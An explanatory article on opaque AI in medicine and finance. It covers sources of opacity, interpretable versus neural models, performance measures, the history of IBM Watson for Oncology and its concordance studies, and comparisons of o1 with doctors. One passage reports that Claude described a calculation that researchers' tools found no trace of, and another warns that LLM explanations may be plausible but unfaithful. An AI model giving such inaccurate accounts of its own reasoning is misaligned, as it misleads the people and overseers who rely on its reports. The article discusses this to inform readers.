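# Opaque AI in Medicine and Finance: Performance, Trust, Oversight and Accountability

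## What makes a system's reasoning opaque, and how its performance is measured

Doctors, lenders and investors increasingly act on the output of computer systems whose workings they cannot follow. A hospital may use software to mark suspicious areas on a chest X-ray, a bank may score loan applicants with a model built from past repayments, and a fund may trade on a program's share price forecasts. Most of these systems rely on machine learning. Engineers run a procedure that finds patterns in past examples and stores them as numbers, instead of writing the rules by hand, as earlier programmers did. The resulting model can be accurate but very hard to interpret.

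A system is opaque when people cannot tell how it got from its inputs to its output, whatever the cause. A doctor who cannot see why software marked a scan has to judge the mark mainly by the software's past record, so performance measures matter more for an opaque system than for one whose steps anyone can check. If a bank uses an opaque system to turn down a borrower, it may owe the borrower an explanation that nobody at the bank can give.

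### What "cognitive" refers to

"Machine cognition" is a loose name for what such systems do when they handle tasks that require perception, reasoning, prediction or language in people. The name leaves open whether anything inside the machine resembles thought. "Cognitive computing" is a related IBM label, and its showpiece was Watson, which beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. IBM's own accounts of the label differ. In *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, a company profile for the Computing Research Association, the IBM executive John E. Kelly III applied it to systems that "learn at scale, reason with purpose, and naturally interact with humans". Kelly denied that this involved sentience or autonomy, and proposed practical measures such as return on investment and diseases cured. *What is cognitive computing?*, a later page on IBM's website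 by Schneider and Smalley, goes further and describes models that "closely simulate human cognition".

That is a claim about how the system works, and correct answers alone cannot support it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) compares Watson and today's language models to an aircraft, which flies by quite different means from a bird, and calls the term "cognitive computing" loose and often misleading. The philosopher John Searle made a more radical argument in 1980, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in *The Chinese Room Argument*. He argued that a person who knows no Chinese could follow written instructions for matching symbols, pass correct Chinese answers out of a locked room, and understand none of them. Philosophers still dispute what follows from the story, but a hospital can count a system's errors without settling that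 dispute.

### Where opacity comes from

In a 2016 paper, *How the machine "thinks"*, Jenna Burrell traced opacity to secrecy, to readers' lack of technical training, and to the scale at which learned models work. A lender may keep its scoring formula secret from competitors, or from applicants who would game it, and publishing it would end that opacity at once. An applicant with no statistics might not understand the formula, but an adviser could explain it. Even an adviser cannot overcome the opacity that comes from scale. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that a person able to understand each part of a model may still face too many weights and connections to go through, and that developers who retrain every few weeks may replace a version before anyone has finished reviewing it.

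A model much simpler than a neural network can still be opaque because of its size. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) starts from a loan-default model with a single equation, which multiplies together 42 features of the loan and the borrower, each raised to its own power. Every term is visible, but hardly anyone could tell from reading the equation why a given borrower got a given score.

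Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether the result deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person, being the kind of creature they are, could never know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, and thought that many were essentially opaque to humans because they are too fast and complex for any individual or group to reproduce in practice. People can still understand a good deal about a computation they cannot check in this way. Meteorologists, for example, know the equations in a weather simulation, though none of them could redo the calculations. Whether a process is opaque also depends on which elements count as relevant,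 and Humphreys allowed that this varies with the kind of process.

A learned model is also hard to interpret because nobody chose what its internal quantities stand for. The features that a deep network constructs may have no clear meaning for specialists in the field, a problem that *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) calls "representational opacity", using a later term of Humphreys's. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, likewise argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the observer's limits, in which case more skill would not remove it. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle. Their use of "in principle" is broad, though, because it includes cases where the underlying mathematics is not yet known, which further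 research could change.

The training process can be as obscure as the finished model. Training a neural network usually starts with random weights, then repeatedly measures the error on a batch of examples and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) distinguishes "prediction opacity", where people do not know what patterns the finished model encodes, from "learning opacity", where they do not understand how training produced it. Even designers with full access to a training run can face learning opacity. Each adjustment depends on the weights left by earlier ones, so a small difference in the starting values or the data can grow into a substantially different result. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible, since a procedure without these properties would no longer learn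 in the same way.

Updates can also make a system opaque. Suppose a hospital's software rates a scan as low risk in March and the identical scan as high risk in April, after the vendor has retrained the model. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) uses its title term for cases in which expert users cannot tell, on inspection, why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. This can happen because nobody kept the records, because the records sit in technical files that a clinician has no time to open during acute care, or because they reach the clinician in a form that only an engineer could use. Even a simple model can have this problem, as when a bank changes the points on a one-page scorecard and discards the old page. Ferrario and Hatherley think that disclosing every change would not solve the problem, because users would miss the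 few notices that matter. They also reject freezing updates, because the system would then stop matching the conditions in which it is used.

### What a person can inspect in four kinds of model

An *interpretable model* is simple enough that a person can read how each input affects the output. Lumadjeng and colleagues give an invented example, a score for credit-card default that would fit on an index card. Heavy use of the credit limit earns 5 points, a short time in employment 3 points and low age 1 point, and the lender flags anyone who scores 6 or more. Anyone can work through the eight possible combinations and see that the lender flags only people who use their credit heavily and also meet at least one of the other two conditions. An older applicant with heavy credit use and a new job scores 8 and is flagged. The applicant can see that lighter credit use would have reduced the score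 to 3 and avoided the flag.

Judging how well the card works requires repayment records, which show whether the people it flags default more often than others. The card alone can't show this, because its points are rounded values from a fitted equation and "heavy" means only "above the middle value in the lender's past data".

A random forest is harder to interpret. It combines several hundred decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions (is income above this figure? has the applicant missed a payment?) that ends in a prediction, and takes the majority or average of those predictions. An analyst can print every tree and follow one applicant through all of them. With 500 trees and ten questions along each path, that produces 5,000 answers and a vote, perhaps 310 trees predicting default and 190 predicting repayment. The analyst could verify every step and still have no explanation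 short enough to put in a letter.

Researchers disagree about whether lenders need random forests at all. Leo Breiman, the statistician who developed them, gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and concluded that accuracy generally requires complex methods. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman was grading one tree-building program from 1984, which did not try to find the best tree overall, and that today's computers can find small, accurate trees in seconds or minutes. Rudin's more basic argument is that when outcomes are partly random, many different models predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. When Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and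 converts the sum into a probability. Power engineers could read the simpler model, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data.

*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025), by contrast, describes financial institutions reporting that their most accurate models are typically their least transparent, although it also cites work in which interpretable models performed almost as well. It therefore makes sense to build an interpretable model and compare it with the opaque one. Rudin limits this claim about interpretable models to noisy tabular data and accepts that neural networks dominate in images and language, where the correct label is seldom in doubt. Medical images fall between these categories, because two radiologists may disagree over whether a faint shadow is pneumonia.

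A neural network that analyzes X-rays multiplies the brightness of each pixel by learned weights, adds the products, and passes each sum through a simple function. It repeats these steps through many layers until it produces a number, such as 0.83 for pneumonia. An engineer with access can inspect every weight, often millions of them, and every intermediate value for a particular scan. The engineer could confirm that the arithmetic is right, but a radiologist still wouldn't know what in the lung led to 0.83, because the weights aren't labeled.

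Developers therefore often supply a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a model's output produced afterwards by a separate method, such as a heat map or a list of weighted factors. A heat map over the lower left lung suggests that this area influenced the output, but it does not show whether the network responded to fluid, a rib or a mark that the X-ray machine left on the film. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such maps as useful clues but not as mechanistic explanations, which would require researchers to identify the internal features that caused the prediction and then intervene on the network to test the idea.

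A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary language. Its user can inspect the question, the answer and often a *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that the model writes out before or with its answer. Outsiders can examine the weights only if the developer releases them, so secrecy and scale may both make the model opaque. The chain of thought looks like the most readable evidence available from any of these four models, but its value as evidence depends on its *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output.

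Fortune (2025) reported that when researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude an easy question, the model described a calculation that their tools found no evidence of. The missing evidence proves little on its own, because Anthropic said in March 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short and simple prompts. But the case shows that a model's fluent account of its steps does not guarantee that those steps took place.

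An explanation can be plausible or predict accurately without being faithful to the model it describes. Some banks are testing LLMs that turn a list of weighted factors into a paragraph for call-centre staff, and Evite and colleagues warn that these paragraphs may be plausible but unfaithful to the underlying model. On four financial datasets, Lumadjeng and colleagues found that simplifying their equation could reduce its resemblance to the original faster than its ability to predict. A short rule can therefore predict well but explain the original equation poorly. The rule is the reason for a decision if the bank uses it to decide, but if the bank uses the 42-feature equation and prints the short rule in its letters, some letters will give the wrong reason.

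### Measures of performance

Take software that reads scans from 1,000 people, 50 of whom have a tumour. The counts here are invented.

| | Tumour | No tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Software does not flag it | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags (45 out of 50, or 90%). *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag (855 out of 950, also 90%). A patient whose scan is flagged wants to know how likely they are to have a tumour. This is the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who have the disease. Here it is 45 out of 140, or about 32%, so about two-thirds of flags are false alarms.

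The positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is. If 500 of the 1,000 people had tumours, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 450 true flags and 50 false ones, a positive predictive value of 90%. Results from a specialist clinic, where many patients have the disease, are therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a screening programme would produce. Accuracy alone can also be misleading. The software in the table is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, but a program that never flagged anyone would be right in 950 while missing every tumour.

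Most such software produces a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it raises a flag. A lower cut-off catches more tumours but causes more false alarms. The *area under the curve* (AUC) summarises performance across all cut-offs. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms among healthy people. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick person has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sick patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A hospital cannot tell from the AUC which cut-off to use, or whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% risk. When the event is rare, a model can also have a high AUC while most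 of its flags are false. For loan defaults, Lumadjeng and colleagues instead used the area under a curve that plots positive predictive value against sensitivity.

All these measures require a reliable record of who was ill or who defaulted. *Concordance*, the share of cases in which a system's recommendation matches that of human experts, requires only the experts' opinions, so a system can score well by matching experts who are wrong.

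Investment results call for other measures, because a fund can earn a high return simply by taking more risk in a good year. Suppose a model-run fund earned 12% in a year when the stock market returned 8% and safe government bills paid 2%, and suppose its value tends to move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. *Alpha* is the part of an investment return that is not explained by exposure to known sources of risk:

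Alpha = 12 − [2 + 1.2 × (8 − 2)] = 2.8 percentage points.

The *Sharpe ratio* divides the return above the safe rate by the volatility of the returns, here a standard deviation of 20% a year:

Sharpe ratio = (12 − 2) / 20 = 0.5.

Alpha depends on which known risks the analyst includes. The calculation above counts only the market, and much of the 2.8 points might disappear if the analyst also included, for example, the fund's tilt towards small companies. Luck can distort both figures. A fund with a steady Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would need about sixteen years of returns before its average gain over the safe rate was two standard errors above zero, the usual rough threshold for ruling out chance.

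### Trust, oversight and accountability

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system's output. Human oversight means that a person can check, reject or stop that output. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must answer for a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong.

Performance, trust, oversight and accountability can each exist without the others. Users may trust a poor system or distrust a good one, which is why Ferrario and Hatherley separate a system's actual trustworthiness from a user's estimate of it. They treat reliability, meaning continued correct operation, as only one part of trustworthiness, alongside others such as transparency and data governance. Wood and Rebera, whose main subject is military systems, distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve a step before the system proceeds, from a human "on the loop", who watches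 and may intervene. Neither position, they note, ensures that the person can step in when needed. In high-frequency trading, no human is fast enough to do so, but the trading firm may still be held accountable for the losses.

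## The case of IBM Watson in cancer care

No study showed that Watson for Oncology, a program that IBM sold to hospitals from the mid-2010s to recommend cancer treatments, outperformed doctors, though popular accounts often say it did. Nearly all the studies measured how often its recommendations matched those of doctors, which cannot show that its recommendations were better. The reputation came from the original Watson's 2011 win on *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show whose questions have known correct answers.

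### How the quiz system chose an answer

IBM's engineers called the design DeepQA. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how the system began by analysing the clue. Programs parsed the grammar, split compound clues into parts and looked for the word that indicated the type of answer needed. In a clue asking for the country with which Chile shares its longest land border, that word is "country".

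The system then searched for candidate answers in a local store of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and other texts, since it had no access to the web during play. This usually produced several hundred candidates. Later steps could not recover a right answer that the search had missed. The team tuned the search until the right answer appeared in the top 250 for about 85% of clues. A quick filter then cut the list to roughly 100.

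More than 50 scoring programs examined the evidence for each remaining candidate. One clue asked who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, and the search found a sentence saying that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. Counting shared words gave Ford and Nixon almost the same score, but a program that compared grammatical structure scored Nixon higher because he received the pardon. Other programs checked places and dates. For a clue about a tax collector in 1594, a date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

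The last step turned each candidate's scores into a single confidence, an estimate of the probability that the answer was correct. The engineers did not set the weight of each score by hand. They ran the system on old questions with known answers and trained a model to combine the scores. The real arrangement had several layers, with different models for different classes of question, but a single logistic regression with three invented scores is enough to show the principle. Suppose the first score measures how well a country's location fits the clue, the second how prominent the country is in search results, and the third how many words a supporting passage shares with the clue. Training has given them weights of 2, 1 and 1 and an intercept, or starting value, of −2:

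Total = (2 × location) + search + wording − 2

Confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

| Candidate | Location | Search | Wording | Total | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Bolivia | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

Bolivia leads on two of the three scores, but Argentina ranks first because it has a large lead on location, which counts double. (The confidences add up to more than 1 because this simple model calculates each candidate's confidence separately.) The real Watson also ranked Argentina first, although simple search favoured Bolivia because the news often covered its border dispute with Chile.

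Wrong answers cost money on *Jeopardy!*, so the confidence also helped determine whether the system pressed the buzzer. With a cut-off of 0.7, it would not have buzzed here. By 2010, Watson was right about 85% of the time on the 70% of clues where its confidence was highest. Winners of past games typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. The comparison is rough because the human winners also had to beat two rivals to the buzzer.

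The table makes it easy to see why Argentina won, but nobody could have read the real system's scores this way, because a single clue might generate hundreds of thousands of them. Ferrucci and colleagues therefore grouped related scores into an "evidence profile", which showed Argentina ahead on location, supporting passages and source reliability.

### Training by doctors at one hospital

Cancer treatment has no answer key of this kind. Two competent oncologists may recommend different treatments for the same patient, and once the patient receives one, nobody finds out how the other would have worked. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* explained in 2015 that journals and guidelines did not yet contain the right answers for some decisions that top lung cancer specialists make, so the engineers had to model what those specialists did.

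The specialists worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, which agreed in 2012 to train the program. In September 2017 the medical news site STAT published an investigation, which Scientific American reprinted as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* (misdating the original to 2016). STAT found that the recommendations came entirely from the hospital's training. Its doctors decided which facts about a patient the program needed and which treatments it should show in green ("recommended"), orange ("for consideration") or red ("not recommended"). The program separately searched the medical literature, including a collection the same doctors had curated, and displayed studies beside its recommendations. These studies were a post-hoc explanation, since they might support a recommendation but had not produced it.

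STAT's reporters sat in on a bladder cancer training session with five IBM engineers and three oncologists. The group had to decide what the program should recommend when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation oncologist, Marisa Kollmeier, pointed out that many of these decisions had no randomised trial behind them and wondered whether an option belonged in green without one, but the group still had to choose the colours. Later sessions would add cases of real patients, but the program learned only from which treatments the doctors preferred, not from whether those patients lived or died.

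Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that vast experience is the next best thing to randomised trials. That is a fair defence of the advice as expert opinion, but a doctor using the program needed to know whose opinion it was. Ethicists have separately objected that such a ranking leaves out the patient's own values.

Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon at Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea, described cases in which Watson's recommendation did not match the evidence displayed with it. Sometimes, when he entered a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, Watson recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug that he normally used only after such spread. The study displayed in support had tested taxanes in patients whose cancer *had* spread to the lymph nodes, and the program did not show why it had chosen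 the drug for this patient.

Someone in New York presumably had a reason for the ranking, but Kang could not see it on his screen. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019), a study from another Korean hospital, noted that IBM kept the scoring algorithms confidential, so users could not work out the reason from the software either. A developer of the quiz system could at least have opened an evidence profile. The size of a neural network had little to do with the problem here.

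Some hospital staff did not know where Watson's advice came from. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, the medical director of thoracic oncology told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey believed that the database showed how clinicians around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best. Deborah DiSanzo, the head of IBM Watson Health, told STAT that the amount of data removed any bias introduced by the New York training. IBM later said that she had meant Watson in general. A patient could reasonably give a worldwide consultation more weight than the views of a few doctors at one American hospital.

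As a specialist, Kang could see that the study did not fit. UB Songdo Hospital, in Mongolia's capital, had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Nan Chen, whose company owned most of the hospital, considered this the program's great success, because patients who would have depended on generalists now received top-level expertise. Chen may be right, since advice from Memorial Sloan Kettering could easily be better than a generalist's guess. But STAT reported no outcomes for these patients, and a generalist would have been much less likely than Kang to catch a poor recommendation.

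### What the concordance studies measured

Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies covering 2,463 patients in China, India and South Korea. Each study compared Watson with a hospital's multidisciplinary team, the specialists who jointly decide on a patient's treatment. The team's choice was among Watson's "recommended" treatments in 52.7% of cases. Including the "for consideration" treatments raised agreement to 81.5%, based on eight of the studies and 1,807 patients. The 81.5% figure is slightly uncertain, because the paper's counts by cancer stage give 84.2%.

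Agreement varied widely around these averages. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson and reported agreement from 23% to 96%, though one of its tables lists a result of 11.9% for 42 stomach cancer patients in China. In an unpublished test at a Copenhagen hospital, doctors agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it. Leif Jensen, one of the hospital's directors, complained that the program put too much weight on American studies.

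A few results from the review show how much depends on the orange category.

| Country and cancer | Patients | "Recommended" only | With "for consideration" |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, breast | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| China, breast | 1,301 | 25% | 69% |
| China, lung | 310 | 35% | 85% |
| South Korea, colorectal | 69 | 46% | 87% |
| South Korea, thyroid | 207 | 77% | 77% |

The more treatments a program lists as acceptable, the more likely the list is to include the doctors' choice. The larger figure shows that Watson seldom ruled out the treatment doctors chose, but a doctor choosing between several acceptable drugs needs the smaller figure.

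Many disagreements had little to do with medical judgement. Watson recommended drugs that Chinese regulators had not yet approved or that Korean public insurance did not cover. Chinese researchers calculated that adding two locally used drugs to its options would have raised agreement on lung cancer from 65.8% to 93.2%. At their hospital, Watson also recommended standard chemoradiotherapy for a lung cancer patient without taking account of the patient's active tuberculosis. The doctors treated the tuberculosis first because chemoradiotherapy might have let it spread fatally, and their decision lowered Watson's concordance.

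Agreement can also change when doctors change the treatments they choose. In a Korean study of 656 patients, Watson's agreement with the hospital team on metastatic colon cancer was 64.2% before public insurance covered biologic drugs, a newer class of targeted treatment. Once insurance covered them, the doctors switched to the new drugs while Watson still tended to recommend older chemotherapy, and agreement fell to 20.3%.

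For the same reason, even very high agreement could not have shown that Watson was better than doctors. Suppose each of 100 patients has one best treatment, and doctors choose it for 80 of them. A program that copied every decision would have 100% concordance but be right only 80 times, as often as the doctors. A perfect program would disagree with the doctors on the 20 cases they got wrong, so its concordance would be 80%. A program that repeated the doctors' 20 mistakes and added 20 of its own would have the same concordance as the perfect program, but it would be right only 60 times.

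Low agreement is more informative when the doctors are good. If doctors are right in 80% of cases and a program agrees with them in 33%, the program can be right in at most 53%, which is the 33% where they agree plus the 20% where the doctors are wrong. This limit assumes that each patient has a single best treatment, but oncologists often have several reasonable ones to choose from.

A hospital could also raise the score by adding its own usual treatments to the program. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand added local treatments to Watson, and Chen, who managed the program there, said the hospital's oncologists saw little point in getting back recommendations they had just put in.

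Three of the studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed measured survival, two in colorectal cancer and one in stomach cancer. All three found that patients lived longer when their treatment matched Watson's advice. In the stomach cancer study, these patients survived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. But patients were not randomly assigned to follow the advice. Across many of the studies, doctors departed from Watson more often when patients were old, frail or at a late stage of disease, and such patients tend to die sooner on any treatment. Wu and colleagues raise the possibility that this explains the result of one colorectal study, in which advanced disease was associated with both lower agreement and poorer survival. Statistical adjustment can help, but only with differences that appear in the patients' records.

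Another study, *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019), tested whether Watson changed doctors' choices. American oncologists read descriptions of breast cancer patients, first without and then with Watson's options and data on how similar patients had been treated. Ten oncologists who did not specialise in breast cancer chose a green or orange treatment 75.5% of the time at first and 95.3% of the time after seeing the options. The rate for breast cancer specialists barely changed, from 89.7% to 88.5%.

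The researchers, some of whom worked for IBM, concluded that the program had improved the non-specialists' decisions. But they judged those decisions by Watson's own ranking, so any change towards Watson's preferred treatments counted as an improvement. The specialists' high agreement with Watson gives some reason to think that many of the changes were for the better. However, the specialist who chose "recommended" treatments most often had previously worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering. There were only three specialists, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

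Concordance can support a claim that Watson saves time. At Manipal Hospitals in India, S.P. Somashekhar told STAT that Watson usually matched a board of 20 doctors who typically studied their cases for a week, and that for every case the board discussed there were five it could not. A Chinese study in Zhou and colleagues' analysis estimated the saving at 8.2 minutes per case. If Watson would also have matched the board on the cases it could not discuss, it could have been valuable for those cases without being better than the board. Uhn Lee, who ran the program at Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea, saw a different benefit, which was that junior doctors found it easier to challenge their seniors when survival figures were on a screen in the consulting room.

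A randomised trial could have tested some of these claims, but IBM had not run one when STAT investigated in 2017. According to the Korean researcher Yoon Sup Choi, neither American nor Korean regulators required a trial before IBM sold this kind of decision-support software. Andrew Norden, who had just left his post as a deputy health chief at IBM, said that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes for paratroopers either. The comparison is weak because a cancer patient without Watson still has an oncologist, so it was not obvious, as it is with a parachute, that the program added anything.

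### The abandoned project at MD Anderson

In 2012, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas, began building its own system with IBM, the Oncology Expert Advisor. MD Anderson never used Watson for Oncology. According to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017), the Oncology Expert Advisor was meant to analyse the records of leukaemia and lung cancer patients to help clinicians advise on care and match patients with clinical trials.

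The hospital shelved the project in late 2016. A university audit then found that the hospital had spent $62.1 million and skirted procurement rules, as The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017) reported. According to MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM's AI Ambitions* (2017), IBM received $39 million on a contract that had started at $2.4 million, and after four years the hospital had nothing ready to go beyond pilot tests. The magazine blamed the way the hospital managed and funded the project, and inflated expectations on both sides, more than any particular flaw in the technology.

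Lynda Chin, who led the work, also described technical problems. Medical records were full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes, and teaching a machine to read them proved much harder than anyone had expected. A larger problem was the shortage of patients. Chin wanted to find subgroups who responded to a drug or suffered its side effects. This would have required learning from patients' outcomes, which the New York training did not do. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few for this, and Watson had no network of hospitals to supply more.

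The collapse provides little evidence of how accurate Watson's advice was, because the system never got far enough to be tested in routine care. IBM stressed that Chin's project was separate from Watson for Oncology.

### The 2018 disclosures and the sale

STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (July 2018) described slides that Norden had presented inside IBM a year earlier. The slides listed customers' complaints, including one from a doctor at Jupiter, the Florida hospital where staff spoke of a worldwide consultation. The doctor told IBM that the hospital had bought the product partly for marketing and added, "We can't use it for most cases."

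According to the slides, one or two doctors had trained the program for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases, meaning patients the doctors had made up. IBM used 635 such cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, and chose these numbers without advice from statisticians. In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy plus bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding.

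Norden was equally critical of the concordance studies, writing that they were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". He warned that a rigorous study at that point could be embarrassing and seriously damage the business. He later moved to Cota, the company that supplied the patient data for the American breast cancer study, and was a co-author of that study.

Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the bevacizumab recommendation came from system testing and did not involve a real patient. The documents mentioned no harm to patients. The hospital also defended the synthetic cases, saying that engineers had started with historical records in 2014, but that these reflected old treatments, while doctors could write new cases to reflect current practice. The argument is reasonable, and the Korean colon cancer figures show how quickly practice can change. But synthetic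 cases still need checking against real patients, and they can pass on the preferences of the few doctors who write them.

IBM disputed the report, calling it neither accurate nor timely, according to *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018). The company said that it had issued 11 software releases in the past year and that its oncology and genomics products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals. The new releases may well have fixed some of the faults described in the 2017 slides. The patient and hospital numbers show how widely the products were used, but not whether their advice was good.

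Neither reply dealt fully with what IBM had told its customers. A product page from February 2017 referred to thousands of historical cases. In the spring of 2018 John Kelly, the IBM executive who had once proposed judging such systems by results such as diseases cured, said that Watson had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's data on past patients and their results. Some researchers studying the program went on repeating this mistaken account of where its advice came from. In 2019, eight months after STAT's report, Kim and colleagues attributed Watson's differences from their own team to its training on "thousands of clinical practice cases" from the American hospital.

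IBM announced in January 2022 that it would sell Watson Health's data and analytics assets to the investment firm Francisco Partners for an undisclosed price. Francisco Partners completed the purchase later that year and renamed the business Merative. The assets were largely databases and software, much of which IBM had acquired by buying companies, including the data firm Truven for $2.6 billion and the medical imaging firm Merge for about $1 billion. IBM's list of the main products in the sale did not mention Watson for Oncology. IBM kept the Watson name, which by then had also appeared on products outside medicine, including one for stock picking.

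Researchers have since turned to large language models, and many still test them by how often they agree with doctors. Wu and colleagues found 15 studies that compared such models with hospital cancer teams. Agreement ranged from 16% for an early version of ChatGPT on ten breast cancer patients to 93% for two later models on 171 men with prostate cancer. Nine of the studies had 25 patients or fewer, and all 15 used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

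## Comparisons with doctors and clinical trials

Unlike the Watson concordance studies, some studies check doctors and AI against a separate answer, such as a biopsy result or a diagnosis made weeks later. These studies have found that AI did better than doctors on several tasks. Some test a model working alone on stored records, and others test doctors using software with real patients. Results from the first kind do not reliably predict results from the second. A model that names the right disease may not help patients if doctors ignore it, and software that misses many tumours may still help a radiologist who misses different ones.

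### A language model on written cases

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) compared doctors with OpenAI's o1 models, which are LLMs that produce a long chain of thought before they answer. Their paper, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, appeared in *Science* in April 2026. They ran six experiments, five of which used written cases and a preview version of the model.

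The largest set consisted of 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, difficult real cases that the journal publishes as diagnostic puzzles. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%. On 101 of these cases, the model did better than doctors tested in an earlier study. Most of the cases were published before the model's training data ended, so it might have memorized the answers. But it still scored 73.5% on the later cases, against 79.8% on the earlier ones, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

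Three smaller sets also came with doctors' scores from earlier studies.

| Cases | What the graders scored | o1-preview | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 teaching cases, each in four stages | Write-ups with a perfect mark for reasoning | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 (senior), 16 of 72 (trainees) |
| 5 cases about what to do next | Median score | 89% | 34% |
| 6 unpublished diagnostic cases | Median score | 97% | 74% |

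The doctors in the last two rows could use ordinary references such as internet searches. Other doctors who also had GPT-4 scored hardly any better. The difference in the last row, based on only six unpublished cases, narrowly missed statistical significance. On the teaching cases, the model had no significant lead in listing "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that doctors must rule out. In the remaining set, the model and 553 clinicians estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. The model's clearest advantage was on one case of suspected heart disease.

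The graders gave the near-perfect marks for clear and complete write-ups, and had no way to check their faithfulness. They marked only the model's new answers and compared them with old scores, so they presumably knew they were reading the model's work.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

The last experiment used hospital records and hid the source of each answer. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the procedure. The researchers chose patients at random from those admitted through the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston over two weeks. They took each record as it stood at three moments: triage, when a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor; the emergency doctor's assessment; and admission to a ward or intensive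 care. Two experienced internal medicine physicians, the full o1 model and an older OpenAI model each read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses.

Software then reduced every answer to a plain ranked list and spelled out abbreviations such as "PE" (pulmonary embolism), so that style would not reveal the author. Two other physicians, who had already determined each patient's final diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits, graded the lists from 0 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 meant that the list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it. When asked to guess whether a person or a model had written each list, one physician answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

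| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

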